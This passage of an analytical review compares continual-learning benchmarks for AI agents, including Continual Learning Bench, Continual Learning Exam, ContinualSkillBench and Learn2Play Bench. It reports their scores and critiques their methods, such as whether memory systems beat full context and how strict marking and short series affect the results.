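The published sizes also don't seem to fit the formula. Radio monitoring has three stages in 90 scans, so its stability part should be at most about 4%, but Asawa and colleagues report 13.5% for one system. They may have counted more boundaries or weighted the parts differently.

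Poker tests retention more directly, because two of the three opponents return later. Comparing the first few hands after an opponent returns with the first few hands of the original meeting would show whether the agent remembered anything.

### Twelve systems compared

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* distinguishes agents that learn within the current session's input, in an external store or in the model's weights. The first evaluation covers only the first two kinds. The simplest system, full context, leaves the whole record of earlier problems in the model's input. The others manage their memory in some way:

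- A notepad lets the model keep its own notes, which it updates at every step.
- Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant ones at each step.
- ACE maintains a "playbook" of lessons and revises it after every problem.
- Claude Code and Codex are coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI that shorten the record automatically as it grows.

Apart from Codex, which Asawa and colleagues mostly ran only once, each system went through each series five times with its experience. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

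| Model | System | Normalised reward (%) | Normalised gain (%) | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full context | 22.3 ± 4.1 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 19.0 ± 7.1 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 3.5 ± 5.7 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 15.1 ± 6.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full context | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 18.4 |
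| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 6.6 | 14.6 | 27.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 4.6 ± 2.7 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 8.0 ± 3.3 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 14.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Full context | 10.2 ± 4.4 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | 49.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Full context | 8.0 ± 4.7 | 16.4 ± 3.8 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | −0.2 ± 3.4 | 9.4 ± 3.0 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full context | −5.6 ± 4.1 | 6.2 ± 3.8 | 15.2 |

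Sonnet with full context has the highest reward and gain, though its lead over Claude Code is well within the margin of error. A stronger model doesn't necessarily learn more. Opus 4.7 is larger than Sonnet and cost more to run, but it gained less.

The averages hide big differences between series. The next table converts the published totals for four systems into normalised gain, in percent:

| Series | Sonnet 4.6, full context | GPT-5.4, full context | GPT-5.4, Mem0 | GPT-5.4, ACE |
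|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 24 | 38 | 20 | 0 |
| Bug fixing | 23 | 7 | 27 | 18 |
| Survival estimates | 7 | −2 | −3 | 13 |
| Database questions | 25 | 24 | 36 | 7 |
| Poker | 3 | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| Sales forecasts | 71 | 57 | 42 | 13 |

Sales forecasting accounts for almost half of Sonnet's average. In that series the agent sees only one store's sales for the past year, and the fictional company deletes the older files. A system that saved those files has far more data than one that starts afresh, so part of the gain comes from not losing data. Saving data is useful, but it is an easier kind of learning than working out an opponent's strategy, where none of these four systems gained more than 3%.

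### Does plain context beat a memory system?

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping everything in the input works better than using a system built to manage memory. But the fair comparison is between systems that use the same model, and those results are mixed.

With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained 20.2% and full context 20.1%, at nearly the same cost. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad was slightly ahead. With Sonnet, full context beat the notepad by 7 points, and their intervals don't overlap. ACE is the clearest failure. With GPT-5.4, it gained less than half as much as full context and cost more than three times as much. The highlights of Snorkel AI's interview describe a memory system that cost eight times as much and gained a third as much. This must be ACE, but no single comparison in the table gives both figures. ACE cost eight times as much as Gemini 3 Flash and gained a third as much as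 Sonnet.

None of the memory systems clearly beat full context with the same model, and some did much worse. This doesn't show that managing memory is a bad idea. Mem0 did better than full context on the database questions but worse on radio monitoring, where the agent has to track 13 channels. Mem0 retrieved only ten memories at a time, which may have left out some of the channels.

Small differences in gain are also less reliable than the published intervals suggest. Asawa and colleagues ran each stateless comparison only once, reasoning that order can't affect it. But a language model may respond differently to the same problem each time, and the intervals leave out this variation. GPT-5.4's stateless total at poker ranged from 64 to 142 big blinds depending on which memory system they had attached and then wiped, even though the cards were the same every time. Different instructions in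 each system may explain some of the spread, but chance could easily explain some too.

A single comparison greatly lowered the GPT-5.4 notepad's average gain. Its gain was −48% on the survival series, where its one stateless run happened to score higher than that of any other GPT-5.4 system. Over the other five series its gain averaged 19%, about the same as Sonnet with a notepad over all six. Repeating the stateless runs would take little compute compared with the rest of the evaluation and would show whether the notepad really did so badly.

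### Keeping a wrong belief, or dropping a right one

Some agents formed a belief early in a series and held on to it. In the database series, they worked out the structure of the tables and then had trouble accepting that it might have changed, even though they had been told about the migration. Asawa told Snorkel AI that some agents also fixed on a misleading pattern at the start and kept relying on it despite plenty of contrary evidence.

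In the sales series, one agent showed the opposite fault and inferred far too much from a small change in its score. After a score of 0.945, it decided it had been predicting too many sales of a king-size bed frame in New York, and it cut its forecast to about 228 a year for the next five years. The next score was 0.936, and the agent decided it had predicted too few. Its new forecast rose from 321 to 580. A person would probably have tried something in between. The feedback was a single number covering 75 forecasts, so it couldn't show which ones were too high or too low.

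In the survival series, an agent with a notepad reached its fifteenth dataset, which lacked the traits that defined 28 of the 36 patient groups. Earlier studies had covered those traits. The agent decided that the groups came from "a different study schema" and gave all 28 the same three survival rates. It scored 0.005, while the maximum score averages 0.162.

Better storage wouldn't have helped in this case, because the agent had relevant evidence and judged that it didn't apply. When someone asked Asawa why more expensive memory systems do worse, he said his intuition was that extra processing fills the input with unrelated material, and that a model may tend not to revise something it has already written down as a fact. Asawa and colleagues don't count how often each kind of failure occurred, so we can't tell from the transcripts which kind lowers performance the most.

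An experiment with a newer Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, suggests that the quality of the notes matters. Design Hub's *Why Prompting Isn’t Enough* summarises an article by Lance Martin, who compared three models on the database series. Sonnet 4.6 mostly wrote down failures and guesses, and rarely looked at them again. Opus 4.7 marked its guesses as uncertain but typically checked about 17% of them. Fable 5 checked up to 73% and turned the results into general rules. These figures overstate the difference because they compare Fable's best result with a typical one for Opus. AI Architecture Hub's *How to Build Self‑Correcting Loops with Claude Code’s Fable 5* adds that the agents kept their notes in a shared set of files, so the set-up differs from that of the twelve systems above.

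### What the scores leave open

In late November 2026 the public leaderboard still listed the same twelve systems as at launch, although other leaderboards on the same website already included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Asawa says that Fable did better than Opus and Sonnet in Anthropic's own test, but the public leaderboard has no score for it. The published results therefore cover models from early 2026 and don't show how well the best current ones learn.

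Some figures on the *Continual Learning Bench* website's leaderboard also differ from the paper's. On the leaderboard, full context and Claude Code tie for the highest gain, at 24.1%. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 is ahead of full context, by 22.4% to 18.9%, and the notepad has a gain of 15.6%, twice that in the paper. These differences further weaken the case against memory systems.

A gain of 25% is better than it sounds, because 100% is out of reach. For a perfect score on the database series, an agent would have to answer every question correctly without any exploratory queries, but it can't count the verified purchases in a database without looking. To reach the maximum in the other tasks, it would have to solve every bug in one step and know each poker opponent's strategy from the first hand. A real learner needs time to find these things out. Nobody can say how much of the remaining 75% an excellent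 learner could get until the human results are available.

Much of the hidden structure is invented, including the disease, the furniture shops and the poker opponents, who never vary their strategy. A model can't have read about a fictional disease in training. The bug-fixing series is more realistic because it uses bugs from real projects, but their fixes are public, so a model may have seen some of them in training. On this series, GPT-5.4 with full context scored about half the maximum in its stateless run, and experience added little to its score. A private codebase would avoid the problem of public fixes, but other researchers couldn't inspect the test.

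The series are also short. An employee answers far more than 40 questions about a database, and the database may be migrated many times. Asawa (2026) acknowledges in *Beyond Static Intelligence* that runs of this length may not expose the limits of full context. One limit is the amount of rereading. If every question adds the same amount of text and the model rereads the whole record for each new one, then 400 questions require almost 100 times as much reading as 40. Providers charge less for text the model has recently read, but the bill still grows. The record would also eventually exceed the model's context window.

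Learning in the weights would avoid that growth, and Asawa expects it to do better in the long run. The first evaluation can't test this prediction, because none of the twelve systems changes its weights. The benchmark allows systems that do, and gain could be calculated the same way for them, as long as the experimenters restored the original weights before each problem in the stateless run.

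## Professional assignments and streams built from existing agent tests

Each series in *Continual Learning Bench* repeats one kind of problem, such as questions about a database. In most jobs, an assignment is more likely to lead to a different one that builds on it. *Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on sequences of connected assignments.

More than 50 professionals, including accountants, engineers and researchers, wrote the 600 assignments based on work from their own roles. The assignments are grouped into 120 sequences of five. Zhao and colleagues call each sequence a task, or a ladder, and each assignment a level. "Ladder" is clearer, because a task in most other tests is much smaller. The agent works with real files and with 19 imitation applications for email, team chat, code sharing and similar uses. Anything it changes in an application stays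 changed for the rest of the ladder.

An agent climbs a ladder like this:

1. It receives an assignment, does the work and submits the result.
2. An evaluating agent, which runs on the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, checks the result against a list of criteria that a professional wrote. The list has 27 criteria on average, and the agent under test can't see it.
3. If the result meets every criterion, the agent moves up to the next level.
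4. If it misses even one, the ladder ends and all the remaining levels count as failed. In a more lenient version of the exam, the agent gets one more try at each level, with a hint that names the broad category of its mistake.

The agent goes through all 120 ladders in a fixed order. Its weights stay the same, but it may keep notes and skills from one ladder to the next.

### One ladder, level by level

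One ladder puts the agent in a team whose chips contain an old version of Ibex, a freely available processor design. Newer versions fix bugs and security holes.

1. The agent compares the old design with the newest one, lists every connection and setting that changed, and works out which fixes affect the team's chips (25 criteria).
2. A colleague asks whether the team can trust a counter that records how many instructions the processor has completed. The agent goes back to its list of fixes, simulates the chip, measures the counter's errors and explains each one (26 criteria).
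3. The team decides to keep the old design and patch it. From level 1, the agent knows that one fix needs a signal the old design lacks, so it has to adapt that fix. It then reruns every test from level 2 (28 criteria).
4. A security architect has to approve the patched design. The agent shows which security fixes matter, again starting from the list, and keeps the level 3 patches working (32 criteria).
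5. Customers need a notice of known faults in two chips already on sale, one of which has an even older design. The agent reruns the tests from levels 2 and 4 on that design, finds out when each bug first appeared and corrects an earlier draft of the notice (36 criteria).

Much of what carries over is stored in files, such as the list, the tests and the patches. In 88 of the 120 ladders, a later assignment or its criteria refer to files from an earlier level. An agent could therefore benefit from keeping its files in order, even if it learned no general lessons.

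The ladder is also easier than a real job in that the agent rarely has to build on its own undetected mistakes, because it reaches level 2 only if its list met all 25 criteria.

### Why most ladders end early

Zhao and colleagues tested 17 combinations of a model and a program that runs it as an agent. The table shows the percentage of ladders on which five of these systems passed each level, with the hint and second try:

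| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 85.8 | 56.7 | 39.2 | 33.3 | 23.3 | 47.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 74.2 | 48.3 | 34.2 | 25.0 | 19.2 | 40.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Hermes-Agent | 62.5 | 40.8 | 30.0 | 19.2 | 15.8 | 33.7 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, Codex | 65.0 | 38.3 | 26.7 | 18.3 | 17.5 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, Hermes-Agent | 74.2 | 34.2 | 16.7 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 26.7 |

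Claude Code with Opus 5 did best, passing 47.7% of the levels and completing 23.3% of the ladders (28 of 120). With only one try and no hint, it passed 42.2% of the levels and completed 20.0% of the ladders. The results do not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

The rules alone could produce the low share of complete ladders, so it isn't necessarily evidence of a failure to learn. A system that never learns or forgets anything and passes 75% of the levels it reaches would complete 0.75⁵, or 24%, of the ladders and pass 46% of all the levels. These are almost exactly the scores of Opus 5.

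Later levels also have more criteria, rising from an average of 19 at level 1 to 37 at level 5, and the agent has to meet them all. If it had an independent 98% chance of meeting each criterion, it would pass 68% of levels with 19 criteria but only 47% of levels with 37.

Opus 5 passed 86% of the first levels it attempted, then 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% of those it reached at each of the next four levels. Its success rate didn't fall steadily as the lists grew, so its earlier experience may have helped. But the ladders on which it reached level 4 were probably in fields where it was strong from the start, which would also keep the later rates up.

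A run without earlier experience could help separate these explanations, but Zhao and colleagues don't report one. They say that resetting the agent before each ladder would show how much it gains from knowledge retained across ladders. Their software can also start an agent at any level with the earlier files already prepared, so researchers could test learning within a ladder by giving a new agent and an experienced one the same files at level 5 and comparing their success. For now, the exam is a demanding test of long, connected professional work, but its scores can't be used to calculate how much an agent gains from experience.

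The second try doesn't fill this gap. It raised the share of levels passed for 16 of the 17 systems, by a median of 5.3 points, and Sonnet 5 improved most, from 27.0% to 40.2%. However, a second try would probably help somewhat even without a hint, and Zhao and colleagues didn't test that case. One system got 1.3 points worse despite the extra chance, so the scores probably vary by at least that much from run to run.

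Agents may also fail some levels because the marking is strict. The evaluating agent agreed with human markers on 96.9% of 732 individual criteria, but a single wrong "no" fails a whole level. If the evaluating agent wrongly rejected 1% of the criteria that a submission met, flawless work would pass only 83% of the time with 19 criteria and 69% with 37. Zhao and colleagues report the agreement rate for individual criteria but not for whole levels.

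Scores also depend heavily on the program around the model. With the same six models, Hermes-Agent passed 28.2% of levels on average, while OpenClaw, a similar program, passed 16.8%. Hermes-Agent may handle memory better, or it may be better at using tools. A gain score would also help distinguish between these explanations.

### A hundred subtasks in a row

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) ran agents both with and without their experience. The benchmark has five streams of 100 subtasks each, in law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics, all taken from existing tests. A language model labelled the skills each subtask needs and judged whether doing one subtask would help with another. The researchers then ordered each stream from easier to harder, placing subtasks early if they might help with many others. Two people checked 400 of the model's judgements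 and agreed with 89%.

After each subtask, the agent sees feedback and can write or revise "skills", which are reusable instructions that it keeps in a library. In the comparison run, the agent starts every subtask with an empty library and no record of earlier ones. The table shows the gain from experience, in points on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Stream | GPT-4o | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.7 |
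|---|---|---|---|
| Law | −0.6 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Finance | 5.0 | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| Healthcare | 12.7 | 23.5 | 20.9 |
| Office work | 7.7 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Mathematics | 10.0 | 7.5 | −0.8 |
| Average | 7.0 | 8.4 | 6.1 |

Experience helped in 13 of the 15 cases. The main results have no margins of error, though, and with 100 subtasks per stream, a difference of a few points could be due to chance.

On healthcare questions where the answer had to match a reference exactly, GPT-5.3-Codex went from 32% right to 86%. It can hardly have learned that much medicine from so few examples. It probably learned from the feedback what form of answer the marking program would accept. That is useful, and new employees have to learn it too, but it is much simpler than turning experience into a new skill.

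Guan and colleagues tested whether the skill library caused the gains by adding a third run for two of the models and three of the streams. In this run, the agent kept the record of earlier subtasks and the feedback but had no library. The average scores were 46.5 without any experience, 56.9 with the record alone and 56.8 with the library as well, so the library did not improve the average. It helped when answers had to match exactly, but the record alone usually gave better results on open-ended questions. The memory systems in *Continual Learning Bench* also showed no clear advantage over full context.

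GPT-4o, the weakest of the three models, added more skills to its library than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often. Guan and colleagues think it saved narrow, one-off instructions instead of combining related experiences into general skills.

### Can existing tests make a good stream?

Asawa and colleagues would object to parts of this design, because solving one problem from an existing test may not help with the next. The mathematics stream, for instance, draws on AIME, the competition they gave as an example.

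The gains of 10.0 and 7.5 points on that stream may not contradict them, though they seem to. About seven of GPT-4o's ten points come from a small group of programming subtasks, on which it scored 0% without experience and 58% with it. A score of exactly zero suggests that it was submitting its programs in a way the marking program couldn't accept, and the feedback may have taught it how to submit them correctly. If so, the gain doesn't show that solving one mathematics problem helps with another.

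The ordering only modestly increases opportunities to reuse skills. Guan and colleagues had another model compare the skills that different subtasks require, and found that the previous five subtasks covered 26% of the skills a subtask needed, compared with 20% in a random order.

A better way to reuse old tests is to choose problems that share an environment. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues do this with 109 problems from four existing benchmarks:

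- 22 bugs in xarray, a Python library for handling data, from SWE-bench Verified
- 21 jobs that involve files and other simulated apps, from AppWorld
- 22 measurements of temperatures and melting points in a text-based laboratory, from ScienceWorld
- 44 faulty queries to one financial database, from BIRD-Critic

The agent makes 16 separate attempts at each problem, and its score is the share that succeed. It may learn from these attempts only after scoring, when it also makes more, unscored attempts at the same problem to gain experience. Each score therefore depends only on what the agent learned from earlier problems. Mirtaheri and colleagues ran each stream in five random orders and compared every method with an agent that never learned. All the agents used Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model.

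### Learning in the input, the weights or both

The main purpose of the study was to compare places where an agent can store experience. It used three basic methods:

- In-context learning puts records of past attempts into the model's input, up to about 76,000 tokens. The best version kept one successful attempt per problem and stopped adding more when the space ran out.
- Reinforcement learning changes the weights to make better-than-average attempts more likely. If a success earns 1 and a failure 0, and 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all 16 fail and earn no reward, every attempt is average and the model learns nothing.
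- Self-distillation also changes the weights. A copy of the model sees extra information, such as a successful attempt at the same problem, and the original trains to match the copy's predictions without that information.

Both ways of changing the weights used low-rank adaptation, the small trainable correction that worked well for robots. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, with the best version of in-context learning:

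| Method | xarray | AppWorld | ScienceWorld | BIRD-Critic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Self-distillation | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| In-context learning | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| In-context and self-distillation | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| In-context and reinforcement learning | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

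In-context learning raised the average by almost 21 points, compared with 8 for reinforcement learning alone. Reinforcement learning did about as well only on the longest stream, BIRD-Critic. This fits Asawa's expectation that learning in the weights will help over long periods, but the kind of problem in that stream could explain the result equally well.

Adding reinforcement learning to the best in-context method gained another 2 points, and the average rose in four of the five orders. The benefit was clearer with a version that also kept records of failed attempts, where the gain was 6 points and success rose in all 20 pairs of runs. Self-distillation did poorly by itself, mainly because it lowered success on AppWorld by 13 points. It had more attempts to learn from than the other methods but made fewer weight updates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

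The agents' behaviour suggests why the combination helped. With past attempts in their input, the agents spent less time looking up how the apps and code worked, but they also skipped checks that the new problem needed. On BIRD-Critic, they increasingly submitted a corrected query without first running any queries on the database. Adding reinforcement learning, which favours attempts with above-average rewards, brought back many of these checks.

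In one AppWorld problem, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill equally among four people. An agent with in-context learning alone asked each of its three roommates for $31.25 and submitted without checking. With reinforcement learning added, the agent calculated 119 / 4 = $29.75 and read its payment requests back before submitting. All 16 of its attempts succeeded, compared with 10 of 16 for in-context learning alone. Mirtaheri and colleagues say they haven't shown that the extra checks caused the higher scores. To test this, they would have to force or prevent the checks and see whether the success rate changed.

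### How far the study answers the objection

The gain of 21 points shows that researchers can build a useful stream from existing problems and don't always need to write new ones. Mirtaheri and colleagues chose problems that shared a codebase, a set of apps or a database, as Asawa and colleagues did when they wrote theirs. The study therefore supports Asawa and colleagues' view that problems need a shared structure.

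It is less clear whether the AppWorld agent drew on general knowledge of the apps or adapted old solutions. The 21 problems come from only seven templates, with three variants of each, so in any order 14 of them arrive after the agent has already met a variant of the same template. The ScienceWorld stream is also repetitive, with just two kinds of problem.

Mirtaheri and colleagues also gave agents memories from other environments. Memories from each of the other three streams raised success on xarray, though they can't have contained knowledge of its code. They may have helped with something more general, such as finishing and submitting before time ran out, which agents without experience often failed to do. On AppWorld, memories from elsewhere lowered success, so the useful experience there was much more specific. This test used agents from only one of the five orders.

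Asawa and colleagues also require that a stronger model shouldn't be able to do well through general knowledge alone, which is harder to ensure with old tests. The bugs in xarray are public, so a larger model may have seen the fixes in training or be able to find them without any experience of the project. The best models may therefore have little to gain from experience on a stream where a small model can improve a lot. New benchmarks can have the same weakness, as the bug-fixing series in *Continual Learning Bench* does.

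A stricter test would use only one variant of each template and compare two streams that share some problems. In one stream, all the earlier problems would come from the same environment, and in the other they would come from different ones. The difference in success on the shared problems would show how much knowing the environment helps.

### Games with unfamiliar rules

Earlier benchmarks such as LifelongAgentBench and SWE-Bench-CL, both from 2025, arranged related problems in sequence. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) object in *Learn2Play Bench* that an agent that improves on familiar problems may only be recovering what it knew from its original training. They wrote 20 text games whose rules are new or go against common sense. In one, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch but not by working hard. The agent has five or ten rounds to discover the rules. In half of the games,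 the characters, objects or layout change between rounds while the rules stay the same.

Without any memory of earlier rounds, two of the models improved very little or got worse. With full records of those rounds in its input, Kimi K3 scored 17 points higher in the last rounds than in the first, and Claude Opus 5 scored 11 points higher. Since the rules were new, these gains are better evidence of learning than a gain on public software bugs.

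Li and colleagues' main finding is that keeping full records of an agent's experience can work better than keeping summaries, because the agent can go back to the evidence when a conclusion turns out to be wrong. In one game, they tested a method called EvoTest, which rewrites the agent's instructions after each round. After a single combination of ingredients failed, the new instructions wrongly ruled out many others, including one that would have worked.

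Their scores support this for only one of the two models. With Kimi K3, full records and EvoTest tied for the best average, at 48.0. With Opus 5, EvoTest averaged 51.3 and full records 48.2, even though EvoTest had misled Opus 5 in the ingredients game. A stronger model may write better summaries, as the experiment with Claude Fable 5's notes also suggested.

### Repeated research problems

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives agents streams of three to five related problems, such as forecasting traffic on different road networks. Each problem is a small research project in which the agent gets a dataset and usually has 30 minutes to write code, train models and choose its best solution. Five agents went through the streams with and without access to their earlier sessions.

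To account for how quickly an agent reached its final score, Qin and colleagues also averaged its best score so far over the whole time limit. With a 30-minute limit, an agent that goes from 0 to 80 points after 5 minutes averages 80 × 25/30, or about 67. One that does so after 15 minutes averages 40, although both finish with 80.

All five agents did 3 to 21 points better on this measure when they kept their experience. But only Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better solutions, by almost 8 points. The other four agents' final scores changed by less than 1 point. On average, agents that kept their experience led by 24 points after a quarter of the time, but by only about 1 point at the end.

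Most of the early lead came from reaching a first working solution sooner or starting with a better one. Qin and colleagues found no sign that the agents improved faster after that. In tests of GPT-5.6-Sol on one stream, the lead in speed shrank as the time limit grew from 15 minutes to an hour. An agent that starts afresh can use the extra time to rediscover much of what the experienced one already knew, so the value of experience depends on the time allowed for each problem.
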